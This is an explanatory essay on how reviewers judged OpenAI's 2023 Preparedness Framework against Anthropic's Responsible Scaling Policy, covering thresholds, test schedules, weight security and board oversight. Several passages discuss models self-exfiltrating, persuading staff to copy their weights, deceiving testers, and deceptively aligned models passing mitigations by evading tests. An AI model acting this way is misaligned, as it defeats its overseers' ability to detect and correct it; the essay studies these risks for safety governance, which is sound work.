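# How outside reviewers judged OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (December 2023)

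## What did OpenAI publish, and how did it differ from Anthropic's policy?

On 18 December 2023, OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a 27-page policy on catastrophic risks from its most capable AI models. The policy set out which dangers OpenAI would test its models for, how it would grade the results, and at what grade it would withhold a model or stop developing it. That day Aleksander Madry, OpenAI's head of preparedness, summed up the case for it by telling Axios, "We really need to have science" (*OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk*, 2023).

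Anthropic, a rival company founded by former OpenAI staff, put its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP; Anthropic, 2023) into effect on 19 September, three months before OpenAI published its framework. Anthropic had help from ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests models for dangerous abilities. Most people who reviewed OpenAI's document could therefore compare it with Anthropic's.

### How the framework works

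OpenAI defines catastrophic risk as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or kill or severely harm many people. This includes human extinction, but also much smaller disasters. Anthropic defines it on about the same scale, mentioning thousands of deaths, but also requires that the AI model cause the damage directly and that the damage be of a kind that would not have happened without the model.

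OpenAI tracks four categories of risk:

- **Cybersecurity** covers the use of a model to break into or disrupt computer systems.
- **CBRN** covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.
- **Persuasion** covers convincing people to change their beliefs or act on them. OpenAI puts its tests for deception and social engineering here.
- **Model autonomy** covers what a model can do on its own, up to copying itself, acquiring resources and carrying out AI research.

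OpenAI conceded that this list was almost certainly incomplete and assigned its Preparedness team to keep looking for "unknown unknowns". (The 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* tracks three categories.) Persuasion has no counterpart in Anthropic's policy, which leaves misinformation to other parts of the company's work.

OpenAI rates a model's abilities in each category as Low, Medium, High or Critical risk. In CBRN, Low means the model is about as useful as a textbook or search engine, and Critical means it could help anyone create a known threat. The highest level in any category determines which of OpenAI's commitments apply, so a model with three Lows and one High counts as High. OpenAI's reason is that abilities in different fields may improve at different speeds, so waiting for all of them to rise would mean waiting too long.

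OpenAI scores each model twice, once without safeguards and once with them. For the pre-mitigation score, testers try to bring out the worst the model can do, using prompts tailored to the risk being tested and versions of the model fine-tuned (trained further) for that misuse. For the post-mitigation score, they run the same evaluations with safeguards, or mitigations, in place, such as trained refusals, the removal of dangerous material from the training data, or limits on who gets access. OpenAI published a mock scorecard, with "X%" in place of results, in which a model drops from Medium to Low in persuasion after mitigation.

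Three rules hang on these scores:

- **Deployment:** OpenAI may release a model only if its post-mitigation risk is Medium or below.
- **Development:** OpenAI may develop a model further only if its post-mitigation risk is High or below. Work that makes the model safer may continue regardless.
- **Security:** OpenAI must harden its defences against theft by the time a model's pre-mitigation risk reaches High.

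The security rule depends on the pre-mitigation score because a thief could bypass OpenAI's safeguards. In one of the document's example scenarios, a newly trained model scores High in persuasion. OpenAI holds back the release, secures the model against the foreign disinformation groups likely to steal it, adds mitigations and tests again. OpenAI may release the model if it now scores Medium, but may only continue developing it if it still scores High.

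### The reviewers

In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz went through the framework almost line by line for his AI newsletter. It was better than he had expected, and he was glad it existed. He found many good features in it but called it very vague in several places, and he thought neither OpenAI's policy nor Anthropic's was adequate yet.

On the day OpenAI published the framework, Zach Stein-Perlman (2023) posted *OpenAI: Preparedness framework* on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. He called it a good day for AI safety, but withdrew most of the praise a day later, after looking more closely at where OpenAI had set the High and Critical levels. In *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Akash, another LessWrong author, doubted that voluntary promises by single companies could ever suffice, but set that doubt aside and listed changes that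 OpenAI's team could realistically make.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, sent OpenAI a list of ways the framework improved on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, along with ten suggestions for further improvements. In *Scaling AI Safely*, the Federation of American Scientists compared the two policies criterion by criterion for the US standards agency NIST. It judged both worth having but underspecified and not cautious enough.

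### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic built its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for labs that handle dangerous organisms. ASL-1 is for models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 is for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities, and Anthropic put its own Claude 2 there. A model belongs at ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it shows low-level autonomous abilities. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model, saying that definitions written too early would not last. OpenAI defined all four of its levels at once and admitted that the thresholds were speculative.

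Each AI Safety Level (ASL) in Anthropic's policy requires containment measures for training and storing a model, and deployment measures for using it. Anthropic promised that if its safety work fell behind, it would pause training or delay release until that work caught up.

Akash preferred this structure in one respect, because OpenAI's separate categories suggest that a model is safe once the company has removed a specific dangerous ability. But a model that can design a new biological weapon must be very good at science in general, and that general ability remains after someone tweaks the model to stop it designing weapons. Akash wanted OpenAI to keep its categories and add ASLs on top. Mowshowitz similarly leaned towards adding one or two categories for raw capability and economic value.

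This reading of the RSP is a little generous, because ASL-3 also has specific triggers, namely misuse and self-replication, and Anthropic tests for each separately. The two policies differ in which decisions mitigations can affect. Anthropic assumed that anyone holding the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could undo its trained-in refusals for less than 1% of the cost of training. Refusals therefore do not lower a model's ASL, and Anthropic considers them only when deciding whether people may use the model. OpenAI considers mitigations when deciding whether to release a model and whether to keep developing it. A model with Critical abilities can be trained further if mitigations bring its score down to High.

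OpenAI split the risks up because specialists can design better tests for their own field, and because a narrow problem may need only a narrow fix, whereas a general risk level would force "broader, more disruptive actions". The merit of this approach depends on how much one trusts narrow fixes, and Akash clearly trusts them less than OpenAI does.

Anthropic has since given up much of the original design. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, recommends safeguards for the whole industry but does not commit Anthropic to following them on its own. It uses ASLs only to describe protections Anthropic already has.

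### How often to test

Both companies tied their tests to effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method gets the same result with half the computing power, a training run that uses the same amount of computing power as before counts double. OpenAI promised to test whenever effective compute had more than doubled and after any major algorithmic breakthrough, while Anthropic promised to test at every fourfold increase.

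If a model's effective compute at its last test is 1, Anthropic's next tests come at 4 and 16, and OpenAI's at roughly 2, 4, 8 and 16. Suppose a dangerous ability begins to show at 1.2 and is complete at 3.6. Anthropic's testers would find nothing at 1 and the complete ability at 4. OpenAI's testers would also run a test at about 2, when the ability is partly formed and there is still time to react.

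The starting point of 1.2 favors the argument. Had the ability begun to show at 2, it would have been complete at 6, and Anthropic's test at 4 would have caught it partway through. A threefold increase is about 1.58 doublings, and Anthropic's tests are 2 doublings apart, which leaves a margin of 0.42 of a doubling. If the ability is equally likely to start at any point on this doubling scale, it develops entirely between two tests about one time in five. OpenAI's tests are only one doubling apart, so at least one must fall within the 1.58 doublings over which the ability develops.

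SaferAI cared about this because models have gained abilities quickly before. Its example was in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt without retraining, which emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. SaferAI argued that another ability that changes the risk could conceivably appear over a threefold increase or less, which would make Anthropic's schedule potentially unsafe.

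The move from 5x to 3x is a guess, though a sensible one. In-context learning emerged over a 5x increase, so it would have met at least one of Anthropic's tests, which came at every 4x. OpenAI's schedule could miss abilities too. One that emerged over a 1.5x increase would fall between its tests about four times in ten, compared with seven in ten at Anthropic. The shorter interval is still better at every size of jump, and the main argument against it is cost. Mowshowitz, who also praised it, pointed out that bringing out everything a model can do at every doubling is neither fast nor cheap. Anthropic had suggested that it might test at every 2x once its models reached higher ASLs.

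Anthropic also had what it called a safety buffer. It designed its tests to be triggered by abilities somewhat below the ones it feared, and aimed for a margin of 6x in effective compute. If the real danger begins at 25, for example, any test from about 4.2 upwards should be triggered. The test at 4 is just too early, which is nearly the worst case, but the test at 16 is triggered and Anthropic stops there, before reaching 25. Because the buffer (6x) is larger than the interval between tests (4x), there is always a margin of at least 1.5x left when Anthropic stops.

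OpenAI promised no such margin. A model could cross into High just after one test and train through almost a full doubling before the next. Stein-Perlman considered the buffer one of the best parts of the RSP and wanted OpenAI to adopt something like it, while granting that where the thresholds are set matters more than whether a company says it has a buffer. Forecasting was a partial substitute, because OpenAI's rules also apply when the company predicts that a model will reach a level. SaferAI rated this highly because a good forecast can prevent a dangerous model from being trained, but OpenAI gave few details of how it would forecast.

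For abilities that grow smoothly, Anthropic's arrangement looks safer on paper than OpenAI's, but it works only if testers can detect a weaker form of the ability at a sixth of the compute. If an ability goes from absent to complete over a threefold increase in compute, there is no such early sign, and frequent testing is more useful than a buffer. Anthropic dropped the 6x figure in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to say precisely how large a buffer should be.

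A model can become more dangerous without more compute, because people find better prompts, tools and fine-tuning methods after its release. SaferAI expected that within a year these would outperform anything the evaluators had tried. Anthropic's 2023 policy addressed this by adding tests every three months, however little the compute had grown, and SaferAI advised OpenAI to draw on that approach. OpenAI's testing rule has no calendar interval, although one of its example scenarios mentions monthly evaluations.

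### Protecting the weights

A company's release rules don't restrict someone who has stolen a model's weights. The reviewers thought Anthropic's policy was clearly stronger on preventing such theft. Anthropic promised that before it trained an ASL-3 model, it would make theft unlikely by attackers without state backing and significantly expensive for states. Its policy included an appendix of security measures, such as need-to-know access and hardened hardware.

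OpenAI promised controls "designed to help prevent" theft and left its own security team to assess them. It listed three steps that the rule "might require", such as giving fewer people access. Mowshowitz objected to any use of "might" in that passage. He thought the best time to restrict access had been several years earlier, and that OpenAI, which then led on capabilities, had more to lose from a theft than anyone.

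Akash and SaferAI each proposed a firmer security standard. SaferAI's was more demanding and would have required "Google-level" security before OpenAI trained a Medium-risk model and "military-level" security before it trained a High-risk one.

| Source | When the standard applies | Who should be unable to steal the weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | By the time pre-mitigation risk is High | No general standard; depends on the risk |
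| Anthropic | Before training an ASL-3 model | Non-state attackers (unlikely to succeed); states only at significant expense |
| Akash | Before High | Non-state attackers |
| Akash | Before Critical, or High in autonomy | States as well |
| SaferAI | For training at Medium | Everyone except state-sponsored attackers |
| SaferAI | For training at High | Everyone, including a state-sponsored attacker spending billions |

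Mowshowitz presumed that GPT-4, which was already on the market, scored Medium in cybersecurity. If he was right, SaferAI's standard would have required OpenAI to have Google-level security before training another model like GPT-4, whereas OpenAI's own rule required nothing new until a model approached High.

The Federation of American Scientists argued that Anthropic's promise was not enough. States are the sort of attacker that would want a model capable of catastrophic misuse, it said, so a cautious company would make theft unlikely by any actor.

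### Use inside the company

A footnote in OpenAI's document defines deployment as the range of ways of releasing a technology "for external impact", so the deployment rule does not cover use by OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI may not release a model that still scores High after mitigations, but its researchers may use the model internally, subject to the security rule.

Anthropic's deployment measures cover both internal and external use, while OpenAI's deployment rule covers only external use. For an ASL-3 model, Anthropic promised to keep logs of all internal use for at least 30 days and to monitor them for harmful requests by employees and unexpected attempts by the model to act in the real world. Stein-Perlman pointed out the difference and regretted OpenAI's choice. Akash saw a particular danger in the autonomy category, because a model rated High there can do substantial AI research and,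 if used inside OpenAI, might speed up the development of its own successors. That concern seems right, since such a model would be most useful in the company's own laboratory.

### The quarrel over names

Several reviewers preferred OpenAI's title, "Preparedness Framework", to Anthropic's "Responsible Scaling Policy". Anthropic's title assumes that a company will keep building larger and more capable models, and that it can do so responsibly. Mowshowitz had already called the term inaccurate. The Federation of American Scientists adopted OpenAI's title as its general name for such policies, including Anthropic's. Akash liked OpenAI's title because it prompts policymakers to ask what they should be prepared for.

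Akash also found OpenAI's text much clearer. To Akash, Anthropic's read as corporate, and passages that seemed meant to show the company was serious obscured its main points. Akash was about 80% confident that policymakers and other non-experts would agree, and suggested testing this by giving them an hour with each document and asking them to summarise its concrete points. This is one reader's impression, and Akash acknowledged that it might come down to taste. Anthropic's policy was more specific about testing, however. OpenAI's had only its mock scorecard, while the Federation of American Scientists singled out Anthropic's tests for autonomy as impressively detailed. They included tasks that an evaluator could set and mark, such as secretly altering an open-source language model so that it insults anyone who asks for its birthday.

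A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post complained that it labeled the framework a "responsible scaling policy" (RSP) when OpenAI was gently trying to move past that term. The reply was that "RSP" was imperfect but more or less established, and that usage would probably change only if METR, or several leading companies together, tried to change it.

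## Were the danger levels too high and the safeguards too vague?

Stein-Perlman called the framework's publication a good day for AI safety, though he thought OpenAI's danger levels felt rather high. A day later he feared that they ruined the whole document. He wrote that a system could "very plausibly kill everyone" without reaching Critical in any category, and that if this was true, it was a fatal flaw in a framework of this kind. He asked for counterarguments, and he still preferred the framework to having no such policy.

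The charge is serious because the framework stops development only at the Critical level. If some models rated High could already kill everyone, OpenAI would still be allowed to build one and improve it.

### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI defined the two levels roughly as follows.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | With tools but no human help, finds valuable flaws in well-defended systems and shows how to exploit them; or carries out a whole attack from a detailed plan | With tools but no human help, builds working attacks on unknown flaws of every severity in all software; or, given only a broad goal, plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended systems |
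| CBRN | Enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat; or helps anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to create a threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat; or helps anyone at all to create a known one; or, with the right equipment, makes one from start to finish without human help |
| Persuasion | Writes content as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | Can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |
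| Model autonomy | Does open-ended, new machine-learning work on a real production codebase that would be a significant step towards self-improvement | Survives, copies itself and turns a profit in the outside world with minimal instruction; or can escape through current security; or does AI research entirely on its own |

Stein-Perlman's criticism looks weakest for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. OpenAI's example of a highly dangerous new threat is one comparable to a Class A agent, a US government category for the most dangerous pathogens, which OpenAI estimated could kill millions. A model would pass that threshold well before it could help someone kill everyone with a disease.

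In autonomy the charge is harder to dismiss. Suppose a model does nine-tenths of the work of AI research but needs a person to choose the direction. It isn't doing research "fully autonomously", so it stays at High, although it could be bringing forward a far more dangerous successor. (OpenAI would test the successor too, which gives the company a second chance to stop.)

The scoring also doesn't account for combined risks. A model that could hack a well-defended system when given a detailed plan, sway a national election and help an expert with a new pathogen would score High in three categories, and therefore High overall. OpenAI conceded that its categories were likely to interact but set no rule for such interactions. The text therefore does allow Stein-Perlman's worst case. How plausible that case is depends on how dangerous a nearly Critical model would be, which OpenAI did not estimate.

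A milder criticism concerned catastrophes short of extinction. A model that helps a biology undergraduate make a weapon is rated only High, though it could plausibly cause a catastrophe by OpenAI's definition. SaferAI thought it unacceptable that OpenAI could train such a model with its security at the time. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI described its categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for catastrophe, and he thought several of the Critical levels were well above where he would put a tripwire.

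### Stopping before Critical

Mowshowitz argued that very little separates High from Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can either develop a valuable exploit or carry out an attack from a detailed plan, and a model that can do both is almost at Critical. In CBRN, he thought having taken an introductory course makes little difference, because many people who haven't taken one could get through it with GPT-4 and a digital textbook. He guessed that a few billion people could do so in six months. He also suspected that a model able to help with a new threat in OpenAI's tests could help a dedicated expert with a highly dangerous one. OpenAI partly agreed, since it called a weak new threat a leading indicator of catastrophic ones.

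If the levels are that close, a rule that applies only at Critical comes too late, because the company already has a Critical model when it stops training. Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to halt when further training might plausibly take a model to Critical, before counting any mitigations. If OpenAI reached Critical by accident, he wanted it to stop at once and consider deleting the weights and alerting the authorities. He didn't accept that mitigations could make continued training safe, because the model might do harm during the training itself. If a model can persuade almost anyone of anything, even reading its answers is dangerous, and it might persuade its testers that it isn't persuasive.

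Mowshowitz also wanted some of the levels lowered. One of the two clauses in the cybersecurity definition refers to "all software projects", so a model that could break 95% of the world's software would not meet it, though it might well meet the other clause. He would have written "a majority" or even "a substantial percentage". He thought even a High rating for autonomy was frightening enough to halt development, given how little anyone knew about aligning such a model. Akash asked OpenAI either to lower that threshold or to describe how it would prevent an intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle in which AI improves itself, once its staff were using such models.

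The Federation of American Scientists reached a similar conclusion from one clause of the autonomy definition. A model is Critical if it can "self-exfiltrate under current prevailing security", meaning that it can copy itself out of OpenAI's systems. Once it does, restricted access and every other mitigation no longer matter. The Federation wanted OpenAI not to train or possess any model that came close to being able to do this.

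Whether a model meets this clause depends on the security around it, so the same model would no longer qualify if OpenAI improved its security enough. But OpenAI has to strengthen its security before the model becomes able to escape. If a test finds that ability only afterwards, the model may already have escaped.

OpenAI made some allowance for timing. Its rules also cover forecasts, and it promised to have mitigations in place before a model reached Critical. In one of its example scenarios, the Preparedness team discovers a better prompting technique and projects that a model still in training will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI then halts training until it has mitigations that will keep the score at High. Mowshowitz praised the forecasting clauses and wanted more of them. But the forecast only changes when OpenAI prepares, and he objected to making the model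 at all. In that scenario, OpenAI may resume training once the mitigations are ready, and the finished model can still have Critical abilities without them.

For Critical models, OpenAI also said it would need "dependable evidence" that the model would not begin Critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to. Mowshowitz could imagine such a model in the CBRN category but found it much harder to believe in for the other categories, especially persuasion. OpenAI did not say what would count as dependable evidence. This was the document's only real provision against a model acting on its own aims, and AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* still criticized it in 2025 as "one extremely frustrating sentence".

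### Skilled humans and superhumans

In response to the request for counterarguments in Stein-Perlman's post, one commenter argued that the world already contains many skilled humans who could cause harm and has survived them. The commenter took High, outside autonomy, to mean the ability of an effective, professionally skilled human to cause that kind of harm, and Critical to mean superhuman ability. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, an article published by the online education company DeepLearning.AI, also explained Critical as superhuman ability, except for autonomy.

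This reading makes the thresholds look less arbitrary, and it is a fair reason to think that a model just inside High would not end the world. But it answers only part of the charge, because skilled people are scarce, expensive and mostly unwilling to help with mass murder, while a company can run thousands of copies of a model. OpenAI itself made this point about persuasion, saying that a model could produce anything up to its level of ability at almost no cost. The commenter, who gave Barack Obama and Nelson Mandela as examples of country-wide change agents, also saw the problem there and thought High should begin at the level of a professional negotiator or a politician with a good speechwriter.

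The reading also leaves out autonomy, the category where Stein-Perlman's worst case is easiest to construct, and it doesn't fit all of CBRN. A model that could guide anyone through making a known weapon would be rated Critical, but a patient human expert could presumably guide a pupil through it too. The model is so dangerous because it could teach many more people.

### Vague levels and unfinished tests

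Mowshowitz marked the persuasion section "incomplete" and thought testers could not tell when a model had reached one of its risk levels. He found "country-wide change agent" an odd term with no measure attached, and asked how many people a model would have to persuade, of what, and under what conditions. He also doubted that OpenAI's definition of Medium risk, which compares a model with newspaper op-eds, would still work once a model could tailor its argument to one reader, use voice and images, or keep trying to persuade someone for months.

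The Federation of American Scientists objected to the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" in the CBRN levels because reasonable people will differ about what is meaningful. It had the same complaint about Anthropic's description of a model that would "substantially increase" the risk of misuse. A company that loses money by declaring a model dangerous has a reason to interpret such words in its own favor.

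OpenAI's sample tests were more concrete, and Akash praised them for it. In one, biologists with doctorates write instructions for developing a dangerous pathogen, some using only a search engine and others also using GPT. The mock result, "X% vs X%", shows no difference between the groups. In another, OpenAI checks whether a model can persuade employees to copy its weights to a new location. But OpenAI labelled the tests illustrative and didn't specify in them how large a difference would move a model from Low to Medium.

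A biologist named Gunn was much harsher about the CBRN tests, calling the proposed process nonsense that OpenAI had apparently written without consulting any scientist. Mowshowitz, who reported this criticism, partly defended OpenAI. He agreed with Gunn that a laboratory could not yet run the procedure and learn anything from it, but he didn't think OpenAI had meant it to be ready. He still called the CBRN section a mess and hoped that OpenAI would consult scientists and produce a usable version.

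Six weeks after the framework came out, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a real version of the biology test. The 100 participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 student-level participants. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The biologists got a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, wrote five tasks covering the stages of making a biological weapon and marked the answers without knowing who had used the model.

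Biologists who used GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than those who didn't, and students who used it scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with about 25 people in each group, only a very large effect would have reached significance. OpenAI said it was uncertain whether the increases were meaningful and called for research into how large an increase would need to be to matter.

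This test largely addresses Gunn's complaint, since specialists designed and marked it. But it strengthens the Federation's complaint. Medium risk in CBRN means that a model gives experts "meaningfully improved assistance", and OpenAI had now measured how much GPT-4 helped experts but could not say whether the result, 0.88, was enough to qualify.

### Putting numbers on the risk

Mowshowitz proposed replacing the four levels with a continuous score on which 1 is Low and 4 is Critical. He guessed at the scores for GPT-4-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's newest models: 2.1 in cybersecurity, 1.7 in CBRN (with a question mark), 1.5 in persuasion, 1.8 in autonomy and 2.2 for unknown unknowns.

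Decimal scores would help most near the top of a level. A model at 2.0 and a model at 2.9 are both Medium, so OpenAI may release either. Mowshowitz was mostly comfortable with releasing a 2.0 but definitely not a 2.9. He imagined a GPT-5 that enabled many people with ordinary technical skill to carry out valuable hacks they could never have managed before, but only with their continued help. Because High requires a model to work without human help, this one would probably be Medium. He thought it far from obvious that releasing it would be responsible. However, decimal scores are only as reliable as the tests used to set them, and his own scores were guesses.

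SaferAI asked OpenAI to translate each level of ability into a likelihood and a severity of harm, as other industries do. For the High level in CBRN, one of its scenarios was that an employee leaks the model and a bioterrorist uses it to create a new threat that kills 1% of the population. Evaluators would estimate each step from data where they had it, such as the rate of employee leaks at comparable software companies, and otherwise from expert opinion. SaferAI would have accepted a range as wide as 0.1% to 1%.

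Suppose experts put the chance of the leak at between one in a thousand and one in a hundred, and gave the same range for the chance that the attack follows. The chance of both would then be between one in a million and one in ten thousand. If the attack killed one percent of humanity, or about 80 million people, the expected number of deaths would be between 80 and 8,000. The two tenfold ranges combine into a hundredfold one, and this is only one scenario of many. The estimate is crude, but it lets someone who thinks OpenAI's thresholds are too high say which step the company has underestimated. SaferAI therefore thought the exercise was the best way to settle disagreements about the thresholds.

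SaferAI expected the first risk estimates to be noisy and later ones to improve, as they had in the nuclear industry. The comparison is a little hopeful, because nuclear engineers have decades of records on how often parts fail and there is no such record for AI catastrophes. The Federation of American Scientists also wanted companies to state in numbers how much risk they would accept, but it acknowledged that no standard scientific method existed for measuring catastrophic AI risk. It warned that too much precision could lead developers to simply meet outdated numerical criteria instead of using their judgement.

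### Training until the warning stops

Scoring models after mitigation poses a problem that even perfect thresholds would not solve. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, asked in a comment on Stein-Perlman's post what the "mitigations" would be. If OpenAI simply trained a model against the tests "until the red light stops blinking", he said, the plan was probably worse than not pretending to have one. At the other extreme, he thought the plan would be a clear improvement if OpenAI refused to continue until it understood the mechanism behind the dangerous behaviour in full detail and had removed it by several independent methods.

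The framework permits a great deal between those extremes. It lists kinds of mitigation, such as refusals and filtered training data, but doesn't specify how much of each is enough. Akash, who credited Wentworth with the point, asked OpenAI to give examples of sufficient safeguards or admit that it didn't know of any. If OpenAI agreed that training against the tests wouldn't be enough, Akash wanted it to say so in writing.

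Mowshowitz found a small example in the mock scorecard, where the imaginary model is politically persuasive before mitigation but no more persuasive than a low-quality article afterwards. If OpenAI achieved this by teaching the model to refuse political requests, it still has the ability. He suggested testing with harmless requests that the model would not refuse. For example, a model that can persuade people to keep a gratitude journal can probably also persuade them to buy branded thank-you cards.

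SaferAI described what it called the naive method, in which a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities during training. If the model crosses a threshold, the developer goes back to the last saved copy, changes something such as the mix of training data, and tries again until the model passes. SaferAI argued that such fixes would tend to be shallow, because dangerous abilities are likely to appear late in training, when a model's underlying knowledge is hard to change.

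The method also favours models that only just pass. If OpenAI applies the smallest fix that works in each category, it may end up with a model slightly below the threshold in all of them. On Mowshowitz's scale, OpenAI could release a model that scored 2.9 in all four categories, but would have to hold back one that scored 3.0 in one category and 1.0 in the other three. SaferAI thought the first model might well be more dangerous.

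Worse, repeatedly modifying and retesting a model can select for versions that pass the tests but remain dangerous in use, even if nobody cheats. Suppose a developer tries 100 variations. Five remove the dangerous ability, and ten leave it intact but happen to stop it from showing up under test conditions. Fifteen models pass, and two-thirds of them are still dangerous. SaferAI worried most about a deceptively aligned model, one that behaves well in training while pursuing other aims, because this kind of selection would tend to keep it.

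SaferAI suggested two safer routes, while granting that both needed more research. One is machine unlearning, which tries to strip an ability out of a finished model. The other is to predict from smaller models when a dangerous ability will appear and to build the mitigations in from the start of the final training run. SaferAI tentatively favoured prediction, which OpenAI was already planning to work on. (In 2025, in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company defined its levels by capability and made safeguards a separate requirement.)

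Another commenter in the thread similarly worried that OpenAI might keep tweaking a model until problems no longer showed up in the tests. One reply was that some tests are hard to game. If red-teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, can't get anything dangerous out of it with the mitigations in place, that is good evidence it is safe to release, even if the mitigations look makeshift. This answers the crudest version of the worry well, because a red team can change its approach, unlike a fixed set of questions. But Mowshowitz had pointed out that no small team can find everything the internet will find after release. Red-teaming a model with its mitigations on also doesn't show what it could do if someone stole it and trained away its refusals.

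Another reply was that some mitigations are harder to undo than others. If a model scored High on biological weapons and OpenAI brought it down to Medium by removing enough of the biological literature from its training data, the model would be unlikely to regain that knowledge. The commenter who argued this added that a much more capable model might work out some of what was missing from related material, though theory would be easier to reconstruct than practical know-how.

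## Could the board, or anyone else, stop a dangerous model?

In December 2023, outsiders had reason to wonder who at OpenAI would judge whether a model's mitigations were good enough. On 17 November the board had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not kept it fully informed. Nearly all of the company's roughly 700 employees were ready to leave with him, and he was back within days. The new board had three members: Bret Taylor, formerly of Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora and a member of the old board.

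The press therefore led with the board's power over Altman, as in the headlines of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) and KION's *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models*. SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023) wrongly gave the power to the safety team in its headline, but the article correctly said that it belonged to the board. The safety team could not block anything.

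### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's example of a model that scores High in persuasion also shows who decides at each stage.

1. The Preparedness team, which runs the tests, records the new score in its monthly report and sets out the evidence. It sends the report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the company's leadership and the board.
2. The SAG, a panel of experts from across the company, weighs the evidence, and its chair accepts the score. The Preparedness team works out mitigations with other teams. The SAG agrees to them, and the chair passes the plan up.
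3. The leadership, meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates, accepts the score and approves the plan.
4. The board receives all the documents without having to ask for them. It may reverse the decision or order a different course, but in the example it does neither.

If a severe risk develops quickly, the Preparedness team can ask the SAG to handle its report urgently.

Everyone agrees at every step in both this example and OpenAI's other one, so neither shows how a dispute would be resolved. The rules for a dispute favour the CEO. The leadership appoints the SAG's members and chair in consultation with the board, and it can make decisions without the SAG. OpenAI wrote that the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". It also asked the SAG to keep its recommendations as "non-disruptive" as safety allowed and to treat a pause as the last resort.

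The CEO also decides on changes to the scorecard and to the framework itself, through the same process. OpenAI's rules forbid the release of a High model, but unless the board steps in, the CEO decides whether a model counts as High. The CEO could therefore score a model Medium even if the testers rated it High. OpenAI's two examples differ slightly on the CEO's role in scoring. In the persuasion case, the SAG chair's acceptance of the score is enough to trigger the rules, whereas in the cybersecurity case OpenAI mentions the CEO's agreement first.

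If a CEO is determined to go ahead, then, only the board has the formal power to stop the model.

### An alternative to firing the CEO

Before the framework, the obvious way for the board to stop Altman was to dismiss him, and that had gone badly in November. Mowshowitz was glad that the directors now had another option. SaferAI considered the board's new power one of the framework's notable improvements on Anthropic's policy and thought it added substantial protection.

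Stein-Perlman was pleased too, and called it rare for a leading AI company to give its board specific information, or any specific power besides removing the CEO. A commenter then reminded him that Anthropic had similarly promised to share test results with its board and to require the board's approval for changes to its policy. Stein-Perlman said he was embarrassed to have forgotten this and edited his post. SaferAI's comparison still holds on one point, because OpenAI's board could also reverse a decision about a particular model, and neither promise gave Anthropic's board that power.

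The monthly reports also answered the old board's complaint about Altman by giving directors a source of information other than the CEO. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's New Board Members Are Now the Boss of Sam Altman* made this connection. But the reports aren't guaranteed to stay monthly, because the leadership, the SAG chair and the board may each change their frequency.

Mowshowitz had doubts about how the board's power to overrule OpenAI's leadership would work in practice. He noted that, in theory, whoever can overrule a decision really makes it. But he asked how OpenAI would keep the board fully consulted, and how directors would feel able to press the "overrule button". He also wanted directors to defer to the leadership to the right degree, which is hard to write into a rule.

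### Who should be able to refuse?

Mowshowitz's main objection was that the board's power to reverse the CEO's decision does not make it a veto point, meaning a person or body whose refusal alone stops a model. Under OpenAI's process, the CEO decides whether to proceed or halt, and either decision stands unless the board intervenes. If the CEO decides to proceed and the directors are unsure or slow to act, the model goes ahead.

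He wanted a risky release, or further development past a checkpoint, to need the consent of each of the Preparedness team, the SAG, the leadership and the board. The other three could disagree with the leadership without vetoing its decision, and would leave reasonable decisions to it. He also wanted each body to have a "big red button" to halt everything in an emergency until people had time to think.

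Some made-up numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose each body has an even chance of recognising that a model is too dangerous, and each judges independently. Under OpenAI's rules, only the CEO and the board can stop the model, so it gets through one time in four (ignoring any chance that the testers or the SAG persuade them to stop it). Under Mowshowitz's rules, all four must consent, so it gets through one time in sixteen. But his rules would also block more safe models. If each body wrongly refused one safe model in twenty, OpenAI would hold back about 10% of safe models under its own rules and about 19% under Mowshowitz's.

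In reality the four would not judge independently, because they would all rely on the Preparedness team's reports and the CEO appoints the SAG. The extra vetoes would therefore probably catch fewer dangerous models than independent vetoes would.

Mowshowitz's example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart shortly after launch in 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The engineers could advise against the launch but had no veto, and the people making the decision were under political pressure. He thought his rule would have prevented the disaster. That depends on who would have held the veto. The engineers' employer, Morton Thiokol, at first advised NASA against launching, but its managers withdrew the advice after NASA challenged it, so a veto held by the managers would have achieved nothing. A veto for the SAG would be just as ineffective if the CEO had filled the group with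 people unlikely to use it.

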